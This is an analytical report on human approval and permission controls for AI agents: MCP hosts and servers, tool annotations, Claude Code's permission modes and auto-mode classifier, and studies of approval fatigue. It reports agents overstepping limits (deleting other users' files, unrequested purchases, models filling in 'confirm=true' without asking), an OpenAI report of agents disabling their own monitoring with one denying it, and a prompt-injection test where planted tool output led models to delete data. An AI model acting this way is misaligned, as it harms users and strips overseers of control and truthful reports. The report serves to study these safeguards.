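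Age may also explain part of the gap. The median agent file was four months old, and the median workflow was 17 months old. But developers don't seem to be going back to add what is missing, since 58% of agent files had never changed after the day someone added them. Even after adjusting for age, agent files had a median of 0.4 changes a month, compared with 0.6 for workflows.

People also copy configuration files. About 10% of the files, workflows included, were exact duplicates of files in other, independent repositories. If agent files spread this way, a popular template with sensible permissions could reach many projects whose developers would never write the rules themselves, but a template without any permissions could spread just as easily.

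### What outsiders cannot see

Unlike a website's Content Security Policy (CSP), most agent controls are not publicly visible. An outsider can see whether a remote tool server requires a login, but not whether a developer's sandbox is on or which commands a company allows.

Local tool servers don't appear in internet scans, and Padilla thinks they may be the majority. Scans show fewer than 8,000 servers, but MCP is certainly used much more widely than that. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP's software kits a month, although this isn't a count of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly.

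Authentication makes it harder for researchers to inspect servers' tools. Sohail wanted to check whether tool descriptions contained hidden instructions meant to mislead a model. Of the 76 servers he reached, 63 required a login before listing their tools, and six connections failed. He could check only the seven open ones, and found nothing wrong with them. A company that wants to vet a tool server before connecting to it faces the same obstacle, unless the operator gives it an account.

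The source code of commercial agents can be just as hard to inspect. Wei studied Anthropic's Claude Code through a leaked copy of its source code, as did Barbaste and colleagues. For most other facts about closed products, outsiders depend on what the makers disclose. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 leading agents using public information and correspondence with developers. It found that most developers shared little about safety or evaluations.

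Fuller disclosure of an agent's design still wouldn't show which settings its users choose. Host makers and hosting platforms could count these choices but seldom publish the results. One of the few available figures is for GitHub's tool server, where 17% of users enable read-only mode.

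## Human approval before an agent's destructive actions

Logins, sandboxes and permission rules limit what an agent can reach, but they don't prevent mistakes within those limits. A coding assistant with permission to delete tables in the company database can still delete the wrong one. Asking a person to approve the deletion first can prevent that. In MCP, either the host or the tool server can prompt the user for approval, but neither is required to.

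### Two places to ask

Every tool call passes through the host, so the host can require human approval for any tool, including one whose author never thought about safety. But the host's only information about the tool is its name, description and labels.

The server can determine what the call will do. Before deleting "orders_old", for example, it could check when a program last read the table and include the date in its question. But it has no screen, so it relies on the host to relay its elicitation questions to the user. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a page of the July specification, forbids servers from sending a kind of question that the host doesn't support. The user can accept, decline or close the question without answering.

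The specification also requires servers to handle hosts that can't relay the question, without specifying whether they should then run the tool anyway (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database server in MCP's official registry with a tool that deletes a whole database. The tool asks the user to confirm if the host application supports elicitation, which lets servers put questions to the user. Otherwise, it deletes the database without asking. The coding assistant Cline and the chat application LibreChat don't relay such questions by default, and they don't show their own prompt before MCP calls either, so in both the tool would delete the database without the user's confirmation.

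Failing closed has a cost too, because the server can't see whether the host has already asked. The result depends on both sides:

| Example of a host | Prompts by default | Relays the server's question | If the server fails open | If the server fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Yes | Yes | User answers twice | User answers twice |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | No | Runs after one approval | Refuses, although the user approved |
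| Goose | No | Yes | User answers once | User answers once |
| Cline | No | No | Runs without any approval | Refuses |

Some server developers skip their own confirmation prompt because they expect the host to ask for approval. Yao and colleagues quote developers whose server for the mapping program QGIS skips confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves." Leaving approval to the host would be sensible if hosts did ask for it.

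### Why hosts may not trust annotations

A host that prompts before every call interrupts the user even when the agent only reads a file. Annotations could let it ask more selectively. MCP introduced them in March 2025, with four yes-or-no labels:

- **Read-only:** the tool changes nothing.
- **Destructive:** the tool can delete or overwrite things, not only add them.
- **Idempotent:** repeating the same call has no further effect.
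- **Open-world:** the tool deals with outside systems, such as the web.

The host could then skip the prompt for a tool labelled read-only, but only if it trusted the label. During discussions of annotations for the Model Context Protocol, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a host could use a label it couldn't trust. The protocol's maintainers say they compromised by treating every label as a hint and letting each host decide how much weight to give it. The specification also requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

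A false "read-only" label is more harmful than a false "destructive" label because it removes a prompt the user needed, rather than adding an unnecessary one. A cautious host can therefore act on a "destructive" label from any server but should accept a "read-only" label only from servers it trusts. The maintainers report that most hosts treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. The working group on annotations still lists how annotations relate to trust and human approval as an open question.

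### How many tools have annotations

Three studies from 2026 measured the share of tools without annotations, and their results differ widely. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) sampled 400 local servers at random from the official registry and tried once to start each of them. Only 195 worked, and 58.8% of their tools had no annotations. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) queried all the remote servers in the registry. Of these, 4,838 returned tools, and 26.0% of those tools had no annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 popular servers from GitHub and found that 82.5% of their tools had no annotations.

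| Sample | Tools | Without annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Afsar: random local servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Trofimov and Novikov: all reachable remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Shi and colleagues: popular servers on GitHub | 1,856 | 82.5% |

One publisher accounts for most of the gap between the first two studies. It supplies 45% of the tools in Trofimov and Novikov's census and sets all four labels on all of them. Without that publisher's tools, the share with no annotations rises to 47.2%.

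Chance could account for much of the remaining difference. Every server in Afsar's sample annotated either all of its tools or none of them, and one server had 300 tools, 11% of all tools in the sample. If that server's author had chosen differently, the result would have moved by 11 percentage points, about the size of the remaining difference. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 122 (63%) had no annotations.

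The result for popular servers is harder to explain. Afsar also tested 24 hand-picked, well-known servers and found that 41.5% of their tools lacked annotations, a smaller share than in the random sample, so popularity doesn't have a consistent effect. Both sets of popular servers are small, and a few servers with many tools could skew the result for either. A reasonable estimate is that about half of the tools on registry servers outside the one large publisher lack annotations.

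If a host follows the specification's cautious default, a missing annotation should do little harm, because the host will only ask for approval too often. But when Yao and colleagues examined 41 hosts, a "destructive" label didn't change the default behaviour of 39 of them. Some prompted regardless of the label, and the rest didn't prompt at all. Developers therefore gain little by labelling their tools, much as website owners gained little from CAA records until certificate companies had to check them.

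### What servers do before a destructive action

Yao and colleagues measured the server's side by reading source code. They took the 200 most popular of the 17,554 public code repositories listed in MCP's registry, plus a random 800 of the others. A program searched these for tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, for example because the name contained "delete" or "send". They also used the program to guess what kind of confirmation each tool had. The researchers then drew 366 tools from those they hadn't used to develop the program, making sure to include some of each kind.

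Two language models from different companies then independently read each tool's code. They judged whether the tool was destructive, meaning that it could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They also classified what the server did before running the tool. A third model settled disagreements, which left 269 destructive tools.

Two people checked 60 of the tools and agreed with how the models had classified the confirmation in 58 of them. They were stricter than the models about what counts as "destructive" and rejected five cases, such as renaming a project, because the action was reversible or harmless. The models also correctly classified 24 test tools and 30 invented servers, including some in which the researchers had hidden the code that determined the right answer.

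The program missed most destructive tools. The researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and found 319 destructive ones, but the program had flagged only 54 of them. They added the missed tools to their estimate and weighted each tool by its chance of selection.

| What the server does before a destructive tool runs | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool destructive but doesn't ask | 20% |
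| Requires a confirmation that the model can give | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

In total, 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation by the server (the first two rows combined), with a margin of error from 82% to 95%. The split between the two rows is much less certain, since the share that does nothing could be from 43% to 88%.

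The model can satisfy the check in the third row without a person's approval. The tool refuses to delete anything unless the call includes an input like "confirm=true", but the model fills in that input itself. In one set of tests, where the user had asked for a deletion, a model added the confirmation to its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without asking the user.

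Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation, which lets a tool ask the user a question through the host, and 19 use it by default before destructive actions. Those 19 repositories contain 168 tools that ask for approval this way. If the host can't relay the question, 130 of the tools (77%) can still run without a person's approval. Of these, 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead, and 30 run without any confirmation. The other 38 refuse to run.

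### How many hosts ask

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 GitHub applications that connect to MCP tool servers. Each had at least ten stars, a rough sign that other people find it useful. Of the 1,714 that could be classified, 638 (37.2%) contained a step that holds a tool call until the user allows it. A language model did the classifying, and its answers were about 97% accurate in a manual check of 30 applications.

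Many more of the applications (77.2%) let the user switch servers or tools on and off, but the user makes that decision in advance. Once a user has enabled a database server's delete tool, the model can delete any table without further approval. In 20% of the applications, the user had neither control.

The share was much higher among well-known products. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 widely used agent systems and found that 15 (71%) let users approve actions as the agent works. They argue that companies converged on human approval because nothing fully automatic has proved as reliable.

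Both studies checked whether an approval step exists, not whether it is on. Yao and colleagues examined the default in 41 popular open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 SDKs). They had an AI agent trace the code that handles an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation. A second agent, from another company, retraced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each. The researchers also ran seven hosts with a harmless test server, and the approval behaviour matched the agents' findings.

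| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the user | 7 | 0 |
| Uses annotations to decide whether to prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Uses a language model to judge the call | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step by default. The exceptions include VS Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, the one that uses annotations. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, but its makers replaced the approval prompt with a language model that judges each call.

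Some findings appear to conflict because a tool can have an approval step without using it by default. Wang and colleagues credit LangChain and Microsoft Agent Framework with runtime approval, while Yao and colleagues found that neither asks for approval by default. Majeed and colleagues cite the desktop assistant 5ire as an application that asks before each tool call, but Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default setup. The two teams may have examined different versions, or the step may be off at installation.

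Hosts also differ in what they do when nobody is there to approve an action. In unattended runs, Codex CLI refuses actions that need approval, as it did with every deletion in the live tests. Crush, another coding agent, asks for approval in normal use but approves calls automatically when it runs unattended.

Yao and colleagues also tested four SDKs that don't ask for approval by default. In each test, a tool's output contained a planted instruction to delete something the user wanted to keep. Four of the five inexpensive models they tried carried out the deletion in about half of their runs, and the fifth never did. Stronger models may resist more often, but in these set-ups the model's own judgement was the only safeguard.

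### What happens when servers and hosts meet

A user is protected if either the host or the server asks for approval, so Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out what would happen under the default settings. In 60.7% of the pairs where the host was an application, the call would run without enforced approval. The host would prompt the user in 31.9%, and the server would get an answer from the user in only 2.9%. In most of the rest, Qwen Code's language model would decide.

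Whether a destructive action needs human approval therefore depends almost entirely on the host's default. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step, and servers do very little to fill that gap. Including the SDKs raises the share without approval to 74.9%.

These percentages count combinations of software, so an obscure chat application has the same weight as VS Code. They also depend on the choice of applications. When the researchers added seven commercial products, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the unapproved share for applications fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. A drop that large implies that almost no destructive call would run unapproved in those seven, at least according to their documentation. If most people use such products, the unapproved share of actual calls could be well below half at default settings. But users can switch prompts off, and some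 approve without reading, which would leave less protection than the defaults suggest.

### Which changes would close the gap

Yao and colleagues recalculated the results for three possible changes. The last column shows how often the user would be asked about tools that their program had flagged but the models judged not to be destructive.

| Default behaviour, 25 applications | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses | User is asked about a harmless tool |
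|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label says the tool is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Having every host relay elicitation requests to users would achieve little, because most servers never send any. More server authors might start using elicitation if host makers supported it, and the calculation leaves out that effect. But a great many would have to adopt it to match what a change in the hosts could do.

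In the third row, the host would follow the specification's cautious default and prompt for every tool that isn't labelled read-only or non-destructive. This would reduce the unapproved share from 60.7% to 5.4% without any work by server authors. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose authors labelled them as safe. Yao and colleagues estimate that including the tools their program missed would raise this share to at least 10.6% across all hosts.

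These figures assume that server authors label their tools honestly. A malicious author could label every tool read-only to avoid the prompts, so a host would have to ignore such labels from servers it doesn't trust and show even more prompts.

The main objection to this change is that it would produce more prompts. The share of harmless tools with suspicious-looking names that trigger a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. That calculation leaves out tools the program never flagged, such as an ordinary search tool, which would also trigger a prompt if it were unlabelled. Trofimov and Novikov's counts give a rough limit for tools in general. Outside the largest publisher, at least 34.5% of tools are labelled read-only or non-destructive, so at most about 65% would trigger a prompt. The share of calls that trigger one could be higher or lower, depending on which tools people use.

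Server authors could lower that number by labelling their harmless tools correctly. They would have a reason to do so, because users would notice the unnecessary prompts. In most hosts today, a missing label doesn't cause that annoyance.

The change in the last row would stop every unapproved deletion but make most of the tools unusable. Only seven of the 25 applications relay elicitation by default, so servers would reject the call in 71% of the pairs, including some where the user had already approved it in the host's own prompt.

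Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, so that servers would need to refuse a call only when nobody had asked for approval. This would fix the case of Gemini CLI in the first table, where a cautious server rejects a call that the user has allowed. However, servers would have to trust the host's declaration, just as hosts now have to trust the server's labels. The declaration would also have to cover the particular call, since a host may ask for approval for some tools but not others.

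### Whether approval belongs to the application developer

According to Yao and colleagues, SDK makers leave approval to application developers by design. This is reasonable because an SDK's maker can't know whether a "send message" tool writes to a test channel or to thousands of customers. The maker also can't know whether the finished application will have a screen to show a prompt, or a person to answer it. A prompt that suits a desktop assistant would stall an overnight job.

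Most SDKs also let developers require human approval. Seven of the 16 have a dedicated option for it, and five others let developers run their own code before each tool call, which they can use to ask the user. The remaining four offer neither.

The SDK makers' argument works only if application developers add the approval step. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Majeed and colleagues report how many applications built on those seven SDKs switch the option on, which would be the most direct test. The figures that Majeed and colleagues do report are discouraging, since 62.8% of the applications they classified have no approval step, and 16 of the 25 popular applications don't require approval by default. The developers of these applications controlled the screen and knew what the application was for, which are the advantages the argument relies on.

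Some developers may have had good reasons for not requiring approval. About 22% of the applications in Majeed and colleagues' sample are tools for building or testing AI systems, and another 10% manage tool servers and have no end users of their own. The MCP maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. Sandboxes can work for commands on the developer's own machine, but not for a company database on a remote server.

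Many application developers also can't tell which tools will be dangerous any better than the SDK's maker can. Nearly 60% of the applications in the sample are general-purpose, typically chatbots that let users connect any servers they like. Workflow platforms such as n8n and Dify in turn leave the decision about when to require approval to the people who build workflows with them.

Developers are also likely to start from whatever the SDK's documentation shows them. Yao and colleagues judged each SDK by its minimal documented use, and in all 16 cases the resulting agent runs destructive tools without asking for approval. A developer who copies such an example and adds a database server gets an assistant that can delete "orders_old" without asking, and may never learn that approval could be switched on.

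## How users weaken or switch off agent controls that are on by default

Most popular open-source hosts don't ask for approval by default, but Anthropic's Claude Code did until August 2026. Users could loosen its approval gate or switch it off, and Anthropic has published data on how many did. The data show how often a default-on control is still in force when the agent tries to run a risky command.

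### How Claude Code handles one command

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to clean up a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues will review. The agent tidies the changes and then tries to run "git push --force", which replaces the copy on the server. The command can erase any work a colleague has added to that copy in the meantime. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes how the developer's settings determine what happens next.

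| Setting | What happens to the force push |
|---|---|
| Manual mode | Claude Code shows the command and waits for the developer to allow or refuse it |
| Manual mode with an allow-rule for "git push" commands | The command runs without a prompt |
| Bypass mode | The command runs without a prompt, as almost everything does |
| Auto mode | A second AI model, the classifier, should block the command unless the developer has specifically approved it |

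An allow-rule is a standing permission for commands that match a pattern. A rule for "npm test" covers one project's tests, but a rule for all Python programs covers nearly everything, because a Python program can run any other command, including the force push.

To use bypass mode, the user starts Claude Code with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" option and accepts a warning that doesn't appear in later sessions. Commands that the user has explicitly forbidden stay blocked. Claude Code still shows a prompt before a deletion it detects as catastrophic, such as removing the whole home folder, but since version 2.1.311, users can switch off that prompt too, with a setting whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY". Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers.

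Auto mode checks an action in three steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. It sets aside very broad allow-rules, such as the one for Python programs, but keeps narrower ones.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without further checks.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, which first makes a quick decision and tends to block when in doubt. If this first pass flags the action, a second pass reasons about it before deciding.

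A rule allowing all "git push" commands would still apply after the first step, so the force push would never reach the classifier. Without such a rule, the classifier compares the command with what the developer asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier's decision, and an attacker's web page from giving it instructions directly.

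The developer asked the agent to clean up the pull request and didn't mention a force push, so the classifier should block one. Even "you can force-push" isn't enough, because the developer also has to name the branch. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

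The classifier's rules also forbid the agent from disabling logging or changing its own permissions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had themselves weakened internal safety monitoring and that one had denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### How many users avoid the prompts

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people used Claude Code while manual approval was still the default. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

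Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. That works for a bad edit, which the user can undo, but less well for a force push, which may finish before anyone reacts.

The rise from 20% to 40% may overstate how much individual users changed. People who reach 750 sessions are unusually heavy users, and some may have disliked prompts from the start. Anthropic also says, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that part of the rise may come from users setting up the product to suit them as they get to know it.

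Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives more detailed figures.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users approved | 61% |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
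| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

An approval rate of 97% is consistent with careful review, because most commands are routine and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic contrasts the figure with users' 39% rejection rate for plans, the outlines that Claude Code can present before it starts work. So users do read some of what they are asked to approve. But they also reject harmless plans because they want the work done differently, a less common reason to refuse a single command.

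The allow-rules are more worrying. Anthropic says that 5% have a rule that permits any shell command and another 43% have one that permits programs such as Python, which is practically the same. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with rules. If they are of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote an almost unlimited one. If they are of users with rules, about 24% of all users had an almost unlimited rule. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

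Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions that started in bypass mode ran inside a container. A developer who uses bypass mode in a container has followed Anthropic's advice and may be better protected than one who clicks through prompts on a laptop.

Skipping the prompts sometimes leads to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. These counts don't show how risky either practice is, because nobody knows how many sessions caused no harm.

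### Why people approve without reading

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are, so the share who read requests carefully may be lower than reported.

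One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they get too many requests. But about 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

Reading an approval prompt closely helps only if it contains what the user needs to know. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in production show just the raw command on one line. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

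### The study with 1,053 testers

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

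The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

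Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That drop fits approval fatigue, though part of it could arise because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Fatigue can't explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

The test environment may explain some of that. The testers were paid to work on someone else's code and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who sees a command that would delete a customer database has a stronger reason to stop. Anthropic also chose clearly dangerous commands, which should favor a classifier with rules against them.

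People did much better in a different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

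| How permission worked | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 59.6% | 18 |
| A model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 53.9% | 10 |
| The participant set rules in advance | about 40% | 10.9 |

Yan's prompts were few and described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount. More than a third concerned something the agent shouldn't have done. In Anthropic's study, one bad command appeared among what could be dozens of harmless ones. So the 13.6% probably reflects that kind of prompt as much as people's ability to supervise.

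Yan's participants still approved many unrequested actions, partly because the actions seemed helpful. Among those asked to approve each action individually, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The group with rules did worst because it rarely used them to decide in advance what the agent could do. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

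### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

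These percentages don't measure how often ordinary sessions end in harm, because they leave out every session that wasn't flagged. Comparing them could also mislead, because if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share would fall even if auto mode prevented no harm.

Auto mode was still opt-in, so users had also chosen their own mode. Those who switched it on may have been more skilled or doing safer work. But auto mode suits long tasks, which give an agent more chances to do damage, so the bias could run either way. The result agrees with the tester study, but the lack of random assignment makes it weaker evidence.

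### What the classifier misses

The share of harmful actions that get past Claude Code's classifier depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Share the classifier missed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to the testers | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent went too far, mostly inside Anthropic | 17% |
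| 24 actions outside the user's intended limits, with the limits unstated | 54% |
| The same 24 actions, with the limits stated | 8% |

The 17% was measured on an earlier version, and the sample was small enough that the true rate for such cases could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, so it rarely gets in the way.

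The last two rows come from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), in which Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, meaning only the user's own but not saying so. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the automatic check approved the deletion.

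With the original requests, Claude Code's check approved 54% of the actions that went too far, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. All three also blocked some legitimate actions, and the researchers found no significant evidence that the checks could distinguish legitimate actions from those that went too far. Stronger models didn't reliably help. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule against them. Once the researchers added the missing limits, the checks approved 8–26% of those actions.

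The sample for Claude Code is tiny, and when the researchers repeated the test on the same 24 actions, misses ranged from 10 to 16. Whatever the exact rate, the misses occur because a classifier can't enforce a limit that the user never stated. The user knows the limit and could refuse the command, if the prompt shows whose files would be deleted and the user reads it.

### The new default and its exceptions

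Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an opt-in preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a safer alternative to bypass mode but still recommended using it in an isolated environment. On 14 August, the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Users who had set another default kept it, though Claude Code might prompt them once to switch.

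Auto mode at first remained opt-in for Enterprise customers and for those who use Claude through its programming interface or a cloud provider. Version 2.1.283 extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, lists what still starts in manual mode:

- unattended runs from the command line
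- applications built with Anthropic's agent SDK
- organisations with the special configuration for US health data

In the first two, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. Organisations can switch off both auto mode and bypass mode for all their developers.

### A stronger default or a weaker check

Auto mode is clearly an improvement for someone who clicks through every prompt. It also restores some protection for users with very broad allow-rules, because it sets those rules aside. Auto mode encourages longer runs with more commands, but if the tester study is a fair guide, the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode as with manual approval for the same number to get through (910 against 116).

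Anthropic's engineers wrote that replacing careful manual approval with the classifier is "arguably a regression", and the company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The 13.6% average may also include a minority of testers who read every prompt. Such users can return to manual mode with a keystroke, but only if they notice that the default has changed and know what they have lost.

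How people compare with the classifier also depends on the task. Yan's participants let through about 40% of unrequested actions when they approved each one, a smaller share than the 54% that Claude Code's classifier missed when users hadn't stated their limits. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that people may do better when the danger depends on what the user meant, and the classifier when the command itself looks dangerous.

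Auto mode is probably the better default for most Claude Code users, because manual mode relies on careful reviewers, who seem to be rare. Most of the evidence for that comes from Anthropic, which benefits when its agent can work for longer without interruption. As with Smithery's shared login, one flaw in a classifier shared by everyone exposes many users.

### What browser warnings suggest about prompts

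Browser makers faced the same problem earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises three findings from that period. Böhme and Köpsell showed in 2010 that people tend to accept dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people paid attention to or understood the permissions that apps requested at installation. But Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design, so users don't inevitably ignore warnings.

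Google applied this lesson by making Chrome's warning about unencrypted sites rare before turning it on for everyone. But Anthropic says developers using Claude Code were prompted to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Chrome's exception for familiar sites also covers only one site at a time, while an allow-rule for Python is more like turning off the warning for every site.

Asking less often might therefore make people more careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that asking about more actions can make a system less safe. This finding is a calculation, not the result of an experiment with people. In Yan's experiment, participants who saw 10 prompts blocked no more unrequested actions than those who saw 18, although seven of the 10 prompts were about actions they should have refused.

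Agent prompts are also harder to answer than browser warnings. A Chrome warning that a connection is unencrypted is true whatever the user is trying to do. But whether "git push --force" is safe depends on the branch, who else has worked on it and what the developer asked for, and the command may not show any of this.

Auto mode still asks the user before a few of the most dangerous actions. If the agent tries to delete the home folder in a terminal session, Claude Code asks for approval and refuses the deletion if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. This protects the folder when the user is away, though the user loses some of the agent's work.

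## Forecasting the protection that optional agent controls will give

Nearly all the counts of agent controls date from 2026, so there is no trend to extend. A forecaster can instead use a reference class, a set of similar past cases with known outcomes. Someone planning a software project, for example, would look up how long comparable projects took instead of adding up the estimated time for each step. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the idea after finding that people tend to underestimate the costs and delays of their own plans.

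It is hard to choose which past controls to use as the reference class. An approval gate that each developer has to switch on resembles Content Security Policy (CSP), which has spread slowly. The same gate is more like Chrome's cookie default if the host's maker switches it on for everyone, and that default reached all of Chrome's users within a year.

### The logistic curve and CSP

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again when few people are left to adopt them. The logistic curve has this shape:

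**p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))**

Here p is the share of sites with the protection in year t, m is the year in which that share reaches half, and k sets the speed. The curve is easier to use in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of sites with the protection divided by the number without it. In that form it becomes a straight line:

**ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(t − m)**

The log-odds rise by k every year and reach zero when half of all sites have the protection, so counts from two years are enough to fit the line. The table uses Helme's counts of sites with a CSP, with the 819,002 sites that responded in 2026 as the denominator for both years.

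| | June 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with a CSP | 79,549 | 170,057 |
| Sites without | 739,453 | 648,945 |
| With ÷ without | 0.108 | 0.262 |
| Log-odds | −2.23 | −1.34 |

The log-odds of a site having some CSP rose by 0.89 in four years, or about 0.22 a year. At that rate, they would rise the remaining 1.34 to zero in six years, and half of the sites would have some CSP around mid-2032.

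*Top 1 Million Analysis June 2022* (Helme, 2022) notes that the crawler failed slightly more often than in the previous crawl, which would make the 2022 count too low. But the sites graded that year totaled about 820,000, almost the same as in 2026, so a fixed base is reasonable for this period. HTTP Archive provides a check from a different sample, in which the log-odds rose by 0.21 between 2024 and 2025.

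### How much the forecast depends on the period

Other pairs of Helme's counts give other dates. Each row below extends the line from the last count in its period.

| Period | Rise in log-odds per year | Half of sites have a CSP |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2015 – Mar 2020 | 0.81 | mid-2023 |
| Aug 2015 – Jun 2026 | 0.47 | spring 2029 |
| Mar 2020 – Jun 2022 | 0.21 | spring 2033 |
| Mar 2020 – Jun 2026 | 0.22 | second half of 2032 |
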